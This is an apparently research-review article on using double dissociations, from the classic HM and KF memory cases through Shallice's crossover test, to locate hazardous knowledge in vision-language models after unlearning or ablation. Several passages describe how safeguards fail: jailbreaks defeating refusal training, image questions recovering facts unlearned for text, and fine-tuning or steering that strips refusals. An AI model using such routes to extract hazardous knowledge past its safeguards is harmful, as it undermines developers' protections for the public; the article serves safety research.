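# Double dissociation as a way to locate harmful capabilities in multimodal models

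## What a double dissociation is and what it is meant to show

In a double dissociation, one injury takes away ability A but leaves ability B intact, while another takes away B but leaves A. Neuropsychologists have used such pairs of injuries since the 1950s to argue that two abilities depend on separate systems in the brain. More recently, researchers have begun to run the same kind of experiment on AI models, where they can choose the injury. One practical reason is to find out whether knowledge removed for written questions is also gone for questions about images. For example, a developer might train a model to forget hazardous facts about a virus until written questions no longer bring them out, but a user might still get them by uploading an image of the virus and asking about "the organism shown here".

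Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, built a test of this kind from harmless facts. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, covers 250 subjects that a model must forget, including people, landmarks and films. Every question comes in two forms with the same answer. For example, one form asks where Taylor Swift was born, and the other shows a photograph of her and asks where the person in it was born. An experimenter can train the model to forget using one form and then test it with the other. Results so far conflict. Liu and colleagues found that forgetting trained with images carried over to text better than the reverse, whereas *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reports stronger transfer from text to images.

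Interpreting a failure to transfer is harder than identifying its direction. If a model can no longer recall a fact from words but still can from pictures, it may have stored the fact twice, or it may have stored it once and lost only the path to it from the name. Neuropsychologists faced a similar question with two patients, who are known in the literature by their initials.

### HM and KF

Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, described HM, a 29-year-old whose epilepsy no drug could control. In September 1953, Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, reaching 8 cm back from their tips and probably destroying the front two thirds of the hippocampus on each side. After the operation, HM's intelligence score was 112, up from 104, but the memory score was 67. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Milner, HM could not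 name any of the food or remember having eaten. Yet patients with this degree of memory loss could remember a three-figure number for several minutes if nobody distracted them. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, a philosophical study of how the inference works, notes that HM had a digit span of six, meaning that HM could immediately repeat back a string of up to six digits.

This is a single dissociation, because one lesion impairs one task (learning new things for the long term) and spares another (holding a few items for a moment). The standard model of the 1960s could explain HM's case with a single line of processing, even though the case looks like evidence for two memory systems. In that model, everything passes through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs plus something more, which HM had lost. The model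 could not explain a patient with impaired short-term memory who could still learn new things for the long term.

Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, tested KF, a 28-year-old man who had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. He repeated a single spoken number correctly on all 20 trials, a pair of numbers on 12 of 20, and a string of three on only 6. His long-term learning was normal. He scored 14.5 on a test of learning word pairs, where people in their twenties average 15.7. He learned a list of ten words in seven hearings, compared with an average of nine for healthy volunteers, and still recalled seven of the words two months later. Davies relates that when Warrington first told Shallice about KF, Shallice replied that such a patient was theoretically impossible.

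Much of the 1969 paper rules out simpler explanations for KF's trouble repeating digits. He could hear them, because when asked to tap whenever a particular number came up in a long spoken list, he caught all 20 occurrences. Difficulty speaking didn't explain the problem either, because he did no better when he pointed to printed digits. Warrington and Shallice then compared his case with those of amnesic patients and called the two together a double dissociation within the memory system. If long-term learning can fail while short-term memory works, and vice versa, then neither can simply be a stage on the way to the other.

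KF's impairment also depended on modality, the kind of input through which material arrives, so his case is relevant to the question about text and images. He had much more trouble with items he heard than with items he saw, and he repeated 19 out of 20 pairs of numbers when they appeared in print. Warrington and Shallice suggested that people may keep a separate short-term store for visual material. Short-term memory may therefore not be a single system, even though KF is the textbook case for treating it as one.

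Later work has complicated the picture but not overturned it. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* describes arguments that amnesic patients fail some immediate-memory tasks, particularly those that depend on spatial processing or on binding features. *Lesions that do or do not impair digit span* reports a complication on the short-term side, based on 816 stroke survivors. Of the 222 with an impaired span, 90% had damage in one or more of five small regions, but even complete destruction of such a region did not consistently produce a lasting impairment.

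### Teuber's definition

Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the idea of double dissociation to the French physician Bouillaud, who wrote in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if each can break down without the other. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber coined the term in 1955, while discussing how damage to the temporal lobes affects vision. Animals and people with such damage have difficulty telling visual patterns apart, which raises the question of whether the temporal lobes serve vision in particular.

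Teuber thought that showing the same patients can still tell objects apart by touch does not answer this, because both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with the visual one more easily disrupted. He called that possibility "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". Experiments by Karl Lashley supported this concern. He had reported that rats became worse at running a complex maze they had learned if a lesion destroyed more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the lesion was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing half. This difference does not imply that rats have separate regions for complex and simple mazes.

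Teuber therefore asked for a second patient. His definition, as Davies sets it out, has three parts:

- Patient A performs normally on Task I and poorly on Task II.
- Patient B performs normally on Task II and poorly on Task I.
- The two patients have lesions in different places.

Patient A's failure on Task II suggests that the task depends on an area that includes the site of A's lesion. Patient B's success on Task II suggests that this area does not extend as far as B's lesion. B's failure on Task I makes it hard to argue that A passed Task I merely because it is easy. The same reasoning applies to Task I with the patients' roles swapped.

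Teuber overstated the case when he wrote that "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out as early as 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically. Some apparent double dissociations are resource artefacts, which arise because different amounts of damage to one shared system affect two tasks differently. The definition has also loosened, because cognitive neuropsychologists, who are more interested in the components of the mind than in locations in the brain, usually drop the third requirement and ask only for the two opposite patterns of performance.

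An association, where one lesion impairs both tasks, has traditionally been treated as weaker evidence than a dissociation. This is because two separate systems may be so close together in the brain that a stroke that destroys one nearly always destroys the other.

Some AI papers use the term more loosely than Teuber did. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a double dissociation in nine configurations of multimodal models, and describes it as an intervention that degrades spatial imagery tasks while affecting symbol manipulation less or not at all. That pattern is a single dissociation unless a second intervention produces the reverse, and it is open to the same doubt as Lashley's maze results.

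### The parts of a vision-language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens and a second step transforms each token separately. The model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that govern these steps, contain what it has learned.

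A vision-language model adds an image encoder and a connector to a language model. The image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and the connector converts those lists into a form the language model can use. In *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) instead divide the system into a vision encoder, a text encoder and a "fusion head" that joins them. In many models the connector is a small projection network that places the converted image among the word tokens, and the same layers then process both. Llama-3.2-Vision instead has dedicated cross-attention layers that bring image information into the processing of the text. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that one of these layers contributes more than any other component to keeping that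 model's answers true to the picture.

A model's design affects where a lesion has to be made. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, the intervention did the most harm in early layers of Qwen3-VL (3 to 8) and late layers of Liquid, BAGEL and Janus-Pro (roughly 21 to 28), in line with where visual information enters each language model. Removing layer 5 is therefore not an equivalent lesion in every model, even if the layers look alike on a diagram.

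### Three kinds of lesion

A lesion here means any deliberate damage to a system that an experimenter inflicts to see which abilities fail. Ablation comes closest to surgery. The experimenter picks out certain weights or internal activity and replaces them with zero, with an average, or with values from another input. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, compare their own ablations to the studies of HM and KF. They give each weight *W* a score,

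*I*(*W*) = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*,

where *L* is the loss, a number that is high when the model finds a given harmful response improbable. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should raise the loss, so the weight helps to produce the response. They take the weights that help most, leave out any that matter much for ordinary tasks, and set the remainder to zero. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers and left most other abilities largely intact. Orgad and colleagues are careful about what this establishes. The weights are necessary for the behaviour but nowhere near sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

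Unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Sarwar and colleagues write the usual objective as a sum, *F*<sub>forget</sub> + λ*F*<sub>retain</sub>, which training minimizes. The first term falls as the model loses the unwanted material, the second rises if the model gets worse at everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, the result would match a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Unlearning is an unusual kind of lesion because the experimenter chooses what the model should lose but has little control over where the changes occur. The changes may spread through the whole network, which would make it hard even to check Teuber's requirement that the lesions be at different sites.

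One recent design gives the lesion a definite location again. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many interchangeable sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which process any one token. The method first moves hazardous knowledge into a particular set of experts, and the developer then releases the model without them. The paper contrasts this with unlearning, which it claims always leaves the knowledge in the released model because the set of weights stays the same. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since overwriting a weight can destroy information as surely as deleting it. But a removable part is useful in an experiment because researchers know what the lesion removed.

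The third kind, modality removal, takes away one type of input. An experimenter can replace the image with random noise at test time, or compare the model with one built without an image encoder or trained without images. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes this kind of comparison between models as a general method, with a model that never had a component standing in for a patient who lost it. It suggests, for example, comparing text-only with speech-trained models to test whether reading by spelling and reading by sound are separate routes. The inference from patients relies on subtractivity, the assumption that damage only removes parts and neither adds new ones nor rearranges the others. This assumption may not hold for a model trained without a component, because its other parts could have developed differently from the start.

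### What counts as a harmful capability

A harmful capability here means hazardous knowledge or skill that a model could contribute to an attack if it tried. The usual measure is a set of multiple-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Experts wrote the questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and chose topics that are close to dangerous information or a component of it, so that the test would not teach anyone to build a weapon. The first version had 4,157 questions. The version used later has 3,668, which *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) lists as 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biosecurity and 408 on chemical security. A low score suggests that the model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model could help with an attack, because it may know the separate facts and still be unable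 to combine them into a working plan.

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer it. Most developers train their models to decline such requests, but users can defeat this training with prompts or other manipulations known as jailbreaks. Li and colleagues favour unlearning because a model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it even when jailbroken. Orgad and colleagues show that the ability to produce harmful answers can be separated from refusal. Their pruned models produced far fewer harmful answers even with refusal disabled, but could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers. When they tried to remove factual knowledge by the same method, they could not separate it cleanly from the model's other abilities. They had located machinery for producing harmful answers rather than a store of hazardous facts.

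A model may fail to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge or because it has learned not to answer, and it is easy to confuse the two in practice. One of the four "unlearning" methods that Liu and colleagues test trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the target. A model trained this way might answer every question asked with pictures but none asked in text, simply because it learned to decline only the text form. An experimenter who wants to locate knowledge has to rule out this explanation first, much as Warrington and Shallice had to rule out deafness.

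### Three ways to store a fact

A model could store a hazardous fact in one of three ways. With an amodal store, the model uses the same knowledge whether the question comes in words or with a picture. With modality-specific stores, it uses a separate store for each form of question. With redundant storage, it has several copies of the fact, or several mechanisms for producing it, and any one of them is enough to answer the question.

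Each arrangement also needs access routes, the processing that leads from an input to a store. In the Taylor Swift example, one route starts from the written name and another from the photograph. The routes are not completely separate, because the question that accompanies the photograph is also in words. "Text route" in the table below therefore means the path from the name to the fact, not the ability to read. The table assumes that a lesion destroys its target completely, damages nothing else, and doesn't change how the remaining parts work. For redundant storage, it also assumes that every copy can be used to answer both forms of question.

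| Arrangement | What the lesion destroys | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodal store | The store | Fail | Fail |
| Amodal store | The text route | Fail | Survive |
| Amodal store | The image route | Survive | Fail |
| Modality-specific stores | The text store, or the route to it | Fail | Survive |
| Modality-specific stores | The image store, or the route to it | Survive | Fail |
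| Redundant storage | One copy, or the route to one copy | Survive | Survive |
| Redundant storage | Every copy | Fail | Fail |
| Redundant storage | A text route that all copies share | Fail | Survive |
| Redundant storage | An image route that all copies share | Survive | Fail |

An experimenter sees only the last two columns and must infer the first. Suppose one lesion abolishes text answers and spares image answers, and a second does the opposite. This meets Teuber's conditions and shows that something in the network is specific to each modality. But either two separate stores or two routes to a single store would produce this result. The developer in the opening example has even less evidence, with only one lesion and half of the pattern.

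The same doubt applied to KF. The neurologist Norman Geschwind attributed conduction aphasia, a disorder much like KF's, to damage in a tract, a bundle of fibres that carries information from one brain region to another. Shallice and Warrington instead held that KF had lost storage capacity. Their double dissociation could not settle the disagreement, so they relied on further experiments on KF.

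The claim that a model has one amodal store is harder to support, because the evidence for it is an association, the pattern that neuropsychologists trust least. Text and image answers may fail together because the lesion hit a shared store, because it damaged the last layers, which every answer must pass through, or because the model now refuses both forms of the question. Control questions help to rule out damage to the last layers. Liu and colleagues include more than 20,000 questions about subjects that the model should still know, and if it answers those in both forms, general damage is unlikely. Control questions are less useful for ruling out the loss of two separate stores at once. An unlearning run that trains on names and photographs together could wipe a text store and an image store in the same pass, and the outcome would look just like the loss of a single store.

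A lesion may have little effect because the model has redundant parts or because the lesion missed its target. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* found two separate bands of layers in the model Emu3, one early and one late, where its intervention lowered scores on nearly the same tasks by nearly the same relative amounts (a correlation of 0.97), and it suggests that the model keeps redundant copies of spatial information. But two successive stages of one process could also produce matching losses, and if the bands were full copies, each should have compensated for damage to the other. Pathways can also be redundant. According to *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models normally recognise objects by drawing directly on the image tokens, and judge spatial relations using information that has first passed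 into the text tokens. When the researchers blocked attention along one pathway, the models could still solve the tasks using the other. Removing a part that a model regularly uses can therefore leave its score unchanged.

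## The case that dissociations reveal separate systems

Some psychologists use double dissociations, in which one injury disrupts only the first of two tasks and another disrupts only the second, as evidence of separate systems. If the tasks depend on different parts of the mind, an injury can in principle destroy either part and spare the other, so researchers who see enough patients should eventually find both kinds of loss. This pattern is much harder to explain if the tasks depend on exactly the same parts. Vallar, quoted by Davies, called double dissociation the "single most powerful tool" of cognitive neuropsychology for showing that components of the mind work independently.

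Supporters can also point to the method's record. KF's case counted against the standard model of memory, and the case of a patient known as GR counted against most 1960s theories of reading, which held that a reader has to turn print into sound before reaching its meaning. GR, a former serviceman with a missile injury to the left side of the brain, read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". He got none of the sounds of "guilty" right but came close to its meaning, so he can't have reached the meaning by sounding the word out. When Freda Newcombe first described these errors to her colleague John Marshall, he replied that they were impossible, much as Shallice did about KF. The reasoning is the same as for a double dissociation, although GR's case isn't one. Damage had removed one route from print to meaning and exposed another that the theories left out.

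### What the inference assumes

Alfonso Caramazza and Max Coltheart, who helped set out the method in the 1980s, acknowledged that it needs assumptions. Davies discusses three of them: modularity, subtractivity and universality.

Modularity is the assumption that the mind consists of components that each make a somewhat independent contribution, like the units of a stereo system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor listed further properties that modules tend to have, but inferring separate systems from a double dissociation does not require a component to have them all. The two systems can also share most of their parts, as long as each uses at least one that the other does not.

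The second assumption, which Coltheart calls subtractivity, is that brain damage can remove components of the normal system but not add new ones. Caramazza called it transparency because it lets a researcher see through the patient's performance to the normal system, minus a part. If the brain rebuilt itself after an injury, the patient's abilities would reflect a new arrangement that healthy people lack. The assumption still allows a patient who can no longer do a task in the usual way to learn to do it with other parts that still work, since this adds no new component. But a good workaround can hide a loss, so the researcher has to look at how the patient does the task as well as at the score.

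Universality is the assumption that everyone without a brain injury has the same components in the same arrangement, even if those components work better in some people than in others. Comparing HM and KF depends on this assumption because they are different people. If KF's memory had been organised in an unusual way before his accident, we could not use his case to interpret HM's. An experimenter who lesions two copies of one AI model can compare them without this assumption, but would need a similar one to draw conclusions about other models.

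Caramazza also argued that averaging the scores of several patients makes sense only if they have the same damage in every respect that matters, which nobody can know in advance. For example, if one patient has lost only the ability to do Task I and another only the ability to do Task II, their average shows a moderate loss on both tasks, which neither patient has. This is why so much of the classic evidence comes from single patients.

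Under these assumptions, Teuber's reasoning about places in the brain also applies to components of the mind. Each patient has lost something that one task requires and the other does not.

### Resource artefacts and the crossover test

The weak point in this argument is that patient B may have lost more of the same thing that patient A lost. Shallice's 1988 book gives the standard treatment of this problem, which is called the resource artefact. His simplest example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, simply because rare words are harder.

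An example shows how even a double dissociation can arise in this way. Suppose that one system performs both tasks, and that *r* measures how much of its resource remains, from 1 in a healthy person to 0 when none is left. Damage lowers *r*, and neither task improves as *r* falls. People score 90% on Task I as long as *r* is at least 0.4, and 10% below that. Their score on Task II is 100*r*%, so it declines steadily. Now suppose that one patient has more damage than another.

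| Patient | Resource left (*r*) | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 90% | 50% |
| B | 0.3 | 10% | 30% |

Patient A does much better on Task I than on Task II, and patient B does better on Task II than on Task I. This looks like a double dissociation if a researcher compares only each patient's two scores, but there is one system, and B has less of it left. Better statistics would not prevent this mistake. Crawford and colleagues proposed in 2003 that a dissociation should require a statistically significant difference between a patient's two scores, but with enough questions both patients would meet that criterion.

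Shallice solved this by comparing the patients with each other on the same task. He required A to score higher than B on Task I, and B to score higher than A on Task II. The two patients in the table don't meet this requirement, because A scores higher on both tasks (90 to 10 and 50 to 30).

Let *f*(*r*) and *g*(*r*) be the scores on Task I and Task II for an amount *r* of a single resource, where *f* and *g* can be any functions that never fall as *r* rises. If A beats B on Task I, then *f*(*r*<sub>A</sub>) > *f*(*r*<sub>B</sub>), so *r*<sub>A</sub> > *r*<sub>B</sub>. If B beats A on Task II, then *g*(*r*<sub>B</sub>) > *g*(*r*<sub>A</sub>), so *r*<sub>B</sub> > *r*<sub>A</sub>. These can't both be true, so a single resource can't produce this pattern, which researchers call a crossover.

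Teuber's older rule, that each patient should be normal on one task and impaired on the other, does not rule out chance differences. Suppose the normal range on Task II starts at 80%, and A scores 79% while B scores 81%. A would count as impaired and B as normal, but chance could easily produce a two-point gap, even if B has the more damaged system. The difference between the patients has to be statistically reliable on both tasks. HM and KF are not borderline cases, since each clearly outperformed the other on one kind of memory.

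Comparing two unlearning runs on a vision-language model can mislead in the same way. Suppose a gentle run, trained on written questions, leaves the model scoring 70% on written questions about a virus and 50% on questions with pictures. A harsher run, trained on pictures, leaves it at 30% and 40%. The first model does better on text than on pictures, and the second does the reverse. But the first model is better than the second at both, so a single store of knowledge that the second run damaged more would explain all four scores. To pass Shallice's test, the model trained to forget with text would have to do worse than the other model on written questions and better on questions with pictures.

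A crossover rules out a single resource, but it does not guarantee that each task has its own component. Davies describes a system with two modules that are each used in both tasks. If Task I relies heavily on the first module and Task II on the second, partial damage to each module in turn can produce a true crossover. A supporter of the inference can accept this example, since the system does contain two separate components, but has to give up the idea that each component belongs to one task. Crossovers in networks with no modules would be a more serious problem for the inference.

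Shallice did not rely on the crossover alone. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists other ways a patient might mislead a researcher, including unusual abilities before the injury, which would violate universality, and reorganisation after it, which would violate subtractivity. His main reply is that conclusions from patients agree with those from healthy people in the areas where researchers have studied both closely, such as short-term memory, reading, writing and visual perception. We would have no reason to expect this agreement if artefacts had produced the dissociations. He also argued that modularity extends beyond the systems that handle input to the central systems behind knowledge, memory and attention.

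### Lesions in language models

Some of the best evidence for this view from AI models comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The study tested six language models, ranging from 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), reasoning about the physical world (9) and social reasoning (9). Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain. The models aren't designed with separate parts for particular kinds of task, so any separation must have emerged in training.

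For each task, the researchers used pairs of questions that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". They then gave every neuron in the second step of each layer a score,

score = (*z* − *z*′) × ∂*m*/∂*z*,

where *z* is the neuron's activity on the original question, *z*′ is its activity on the altered one, and *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the two questions and the model's answer depends on it. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for a task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 per model, and lesioned them while the model worked on a different task. The lesion replaced each neuron's activity with the value it would have had on the altered version of the question.

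Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 when they came from different domains. The figures for each domain, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Domain | Its neurons, its own other tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
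| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

On these averages, language and formal reasoning easily pass Shallice's test. Lesions to language neurons lowered scores on the language tasks by 20.4 points, while lesions from other domains barely changed them. On the formal tasks, lesions to formal-reasoning neurons did the most damage. A model with a language lesion is therefore worse at language than a model with a formal-reasoning lesion, and better at formal reasoning. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, because neither of its differences between domains is statistically significant.

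Han and colleagues also have the kind of evidence Shallice wanted, from a measure that involves no lesion. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Tasks in one domain also use similar words, so the overlap might only reflect vocabulary. But grouping the tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains much better (0.78, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance) than grouping them by similarity of wording (at best 0.39). The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small early model that can do the language tasks but fails at the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another.

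One demonstration shows the double dissociation in a model's prose. Researchers asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons set to zero, it got the physics right but made errors in grammar and word forms. With its physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote well-formed sentences that reached the wrong conclusions. This is a single example, and it required a much larger lesion of 5% of the neurons.

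The size of the main effect depends heavily on the kind of lesion. Inserting activity from an altered question removes information and also pushes the model towards the answer to that other question. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also replaced each neuron's activity with its average. The drop within physical reasoning shrank from 14.9 points to 1.8, which was still larger than the 0.6-point drop in other domains from lesioning the same neurons. Replacing activity with its average is closer to the subtraction Coltheart had in mind, and by that standard the separation is real but small, except for language and formal reasoning.

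Larger lesions were also less selective. Lesioning 0.05% of the neurons caused a drop within a domain about 13 times the drop across domains, but with 5% the ratio was 2.6 (43.0 points against 16.6). The neurons that matter most for a task seem to be specialised, while many of the less important ones serve several domains. Making a task fail completely may require damaging both kinds.

### Whether the lesion hits the right parts

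Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Neuroscientists usually choose brain regions with a contrast localizer instead. They record activity under two conditions that differ mainly in the ability of interest, then choose the regions where activity differs most. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, picked the units that responded most selectively to the sentences, and set them to zero.

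Very small lesions had large effects. Removing 0.125% of the units clearly lowered the scores of ten models on three language benchmarks, while removing the same number of random units hardly changed them. After a 1% lesion, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", whereas after a random lesion of the same size it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

Random lesions rule out the amount of damage as the explanation, but a double dissociation also requires a second lesion that spares language and impairs something else. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for one using localizers for demanding reasoning and social reasoning, but found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models and for social reasoning in only four. They also acknowledge that a model with a language lesion cannot understand the question, so it cannot do any task presented in words.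 If so, such a lesion would lower scores on written questions about weapons without damaging the model's knowledge of weapons.

This seems to contradict the results of Han and colleagues, whose language lesions lowered scores in the other domains by only half a point. Part of the reason may be that the two groups damaged different kinds of units. A neuron that determines whether a verb should be singular or plural is important for a grammar task, but the model can lose it and still follow a question about arithmetic. The units that distinguish sentences from nonsense may do something much more basic.

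Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer a less favorable explanation. Activity in a working network is seldom exactly zero, so setting a unit to zero can disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the unit's normal function. The problem is worse for a few outlier units, whose values can be 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Just rounding these values can ruin a model, and a method that looks for large differences in activity may favor such units. AlKhamissi and colleagues' random lesions do not answer this objection, because a random sample will contain few outliers. However, they ranked units with a statistical test that accounts for variability, so large values alone do not give a unit a higher rank. The published scores alone do not show how much of the damage came from outliers.

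A later test of the method gave poor results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested localizers for social reasoning and mathematics on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. They identified social reasoning units by contrasting ten stories about people's false beliefs with ten about out-of-date photographs, and mathematics units by contrasting hard sums with easy ones. They then compared the effects of setting the most active 1% of units, the least active 1% and a random 1% to zero.

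If the localizers had worked, lesioning the most active units should have done the most harm. It did not do significantly more harm than the random lesions on any of the six benchmarks, and on a set of mathematics problems the least active units mattered more. Lesioning the mathematics units also reduced scores on all three tests of social reasoning by more than lesioning the social-reasoning units did. A defender of separate systems can reply that a poor method's failure to find a system is no evidence that the system doesn't exist, and Han and colleagues did find some separation with a better method. That reply is fair, but if the result depends this much on how researchers choose the units, a failure to find a dissociation means little until they have shown that their method can find one where it exists.

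Jamaa and colleagues tested the five vision-language models on two benchmarks that combine mathematical or scientific questions with images. Even a clear result would not have shown whether the models use separate knowledge for text and image questions, because the localizer used written sums and the study compared kinds of units rather than kinds of input. With only five models, a statistical test could also easily miss a moderate effect.

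### Shared parts and separate parts

Since a part that is necessary for a task may be far from sufficient, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small subnetworks that can do nearly all of a task by themselves. They measured how well a circuit does this with

*F* = (*m*<sub>C</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) / (*m* − *m*<sub>0</sub>),

where *m* is the full model's score, *m*<sub>C</sub> is the score when only the circuit receives information from the real question, and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the score when the whole model receives a corrupted question. For each task, they took the smallest circuit for which *F* was at least 0.85. They did this for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion weights. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as agreement between subject and verb, and five concerned its use, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which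 box.

If the models had one system for the form of language, circuits for the first five tasks should overlap heavily, but they did not. The median overlap, measured as the connections two circuits share divided by all the connections in either, was 0.15 between two form tasks, 0.11 between two use tasks and 0.11 between one of each. Another measure did distinguish the two groups. A circuit for one task performed other tasks in its own group better than tasks in the other group.

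Hanna and colleagues' results are closer to Han and colleagues' than they first appear. Hanna and colleagues' circuits had to be large enough to do most of a task, and on average they included between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections. When Han and colleagues widened their own selection from 0.1% to 5% of neurons, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them fell from 4.3 to 1.4, which is about what Hanna and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because one group counted neurons and the other connections, and their models differed in size. But both sets of results fit the idea that each task uses a specialised core and a much larger set of general-purpose parts around it.

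The most relevant design for the question of text and images comes from work on several languages. A multilingual model might use the same machinery for English and Chinese, separate machinery for each, or some of both, which is close to the choice between an amodal store and modality-specific ones. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They identified weights that were important for English, Chinese and French alike, and weights that were important mainly for one of the three, then set the top 1% of each group to zero. To measure the effect, they used each model's internal activity to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language.

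Lesioning the shared weights reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32%. The language-specific lesions did less general damage and mainly worsened predictions for speakers of the matching language. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models have a shared core that contains specialised parts.

The selective effects are stronger evidence for this conclusion than the shared lesion is, because general damage would not be limited to the speakers of one language. The shared lesion produced an association, but it was very destructive. In one model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to more than 3.7 million. A model in that state has lost almost everything, so its failure in all three languages gives little information about how it stored anything in particular. The study also measured resemblance to brain activity rather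 than knowledge, so it leaves open whether a fact learned in English could still be recalled in French after a lesion to the English weights.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. When a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, for example, these would be two internal signals rather than one. This dissociation concerns harm directly, but not the storage of dangerous knowledge.

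The researchers looked at a model's internal activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. They paid special attention to cases where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, activity for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled activity for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, it resembled activity for harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern at both positions. Activity at the earlier position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and activity at the later one whether the model is about to refuse.

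The researchers used these groups to calculate a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Each is a pattern of activity that they could add to the model to steer it. The two directions have little in common. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things.

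Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the cake as dangerous. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

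Adding the refusal direction in the bomb example also produced "No", which could mean that the model no longer judged the bomb to be harmful. The researchers instead explain that the direction makes words of refusal, including "No", more likely whatever the question. When a reader of the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, asked whether answering "No" counts as refusing, the reply conceded that the effect may be "more shallow" than a decision to decline. The name "refusal direction" may therefore overstate what the direction does.

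Steering adds activity rather than removing a part, so this is not a double dissociation between lesions, and subtractivity doesn't cover it. The effects are also lopsided, since the harmfulness direction changes both the judgement and the refusal, while the refusal direction seems to change only the refusal. A chain in which the judgement of harm feeds into refusal would explain this, just as a single line of processing could explain HM. The closest thing to a lesion in the study is further training that makes a model accept harmful requests. This training removed refusals but barely changed the internal signs of harmfulness, which is one half of a double dissociation. The other half would be an intervention that abolishes the judgement but leaves refusals in place. Models refuse some harmless requests, which suggests that such a state is possible, but these errors occur naturally rather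 than through damage.

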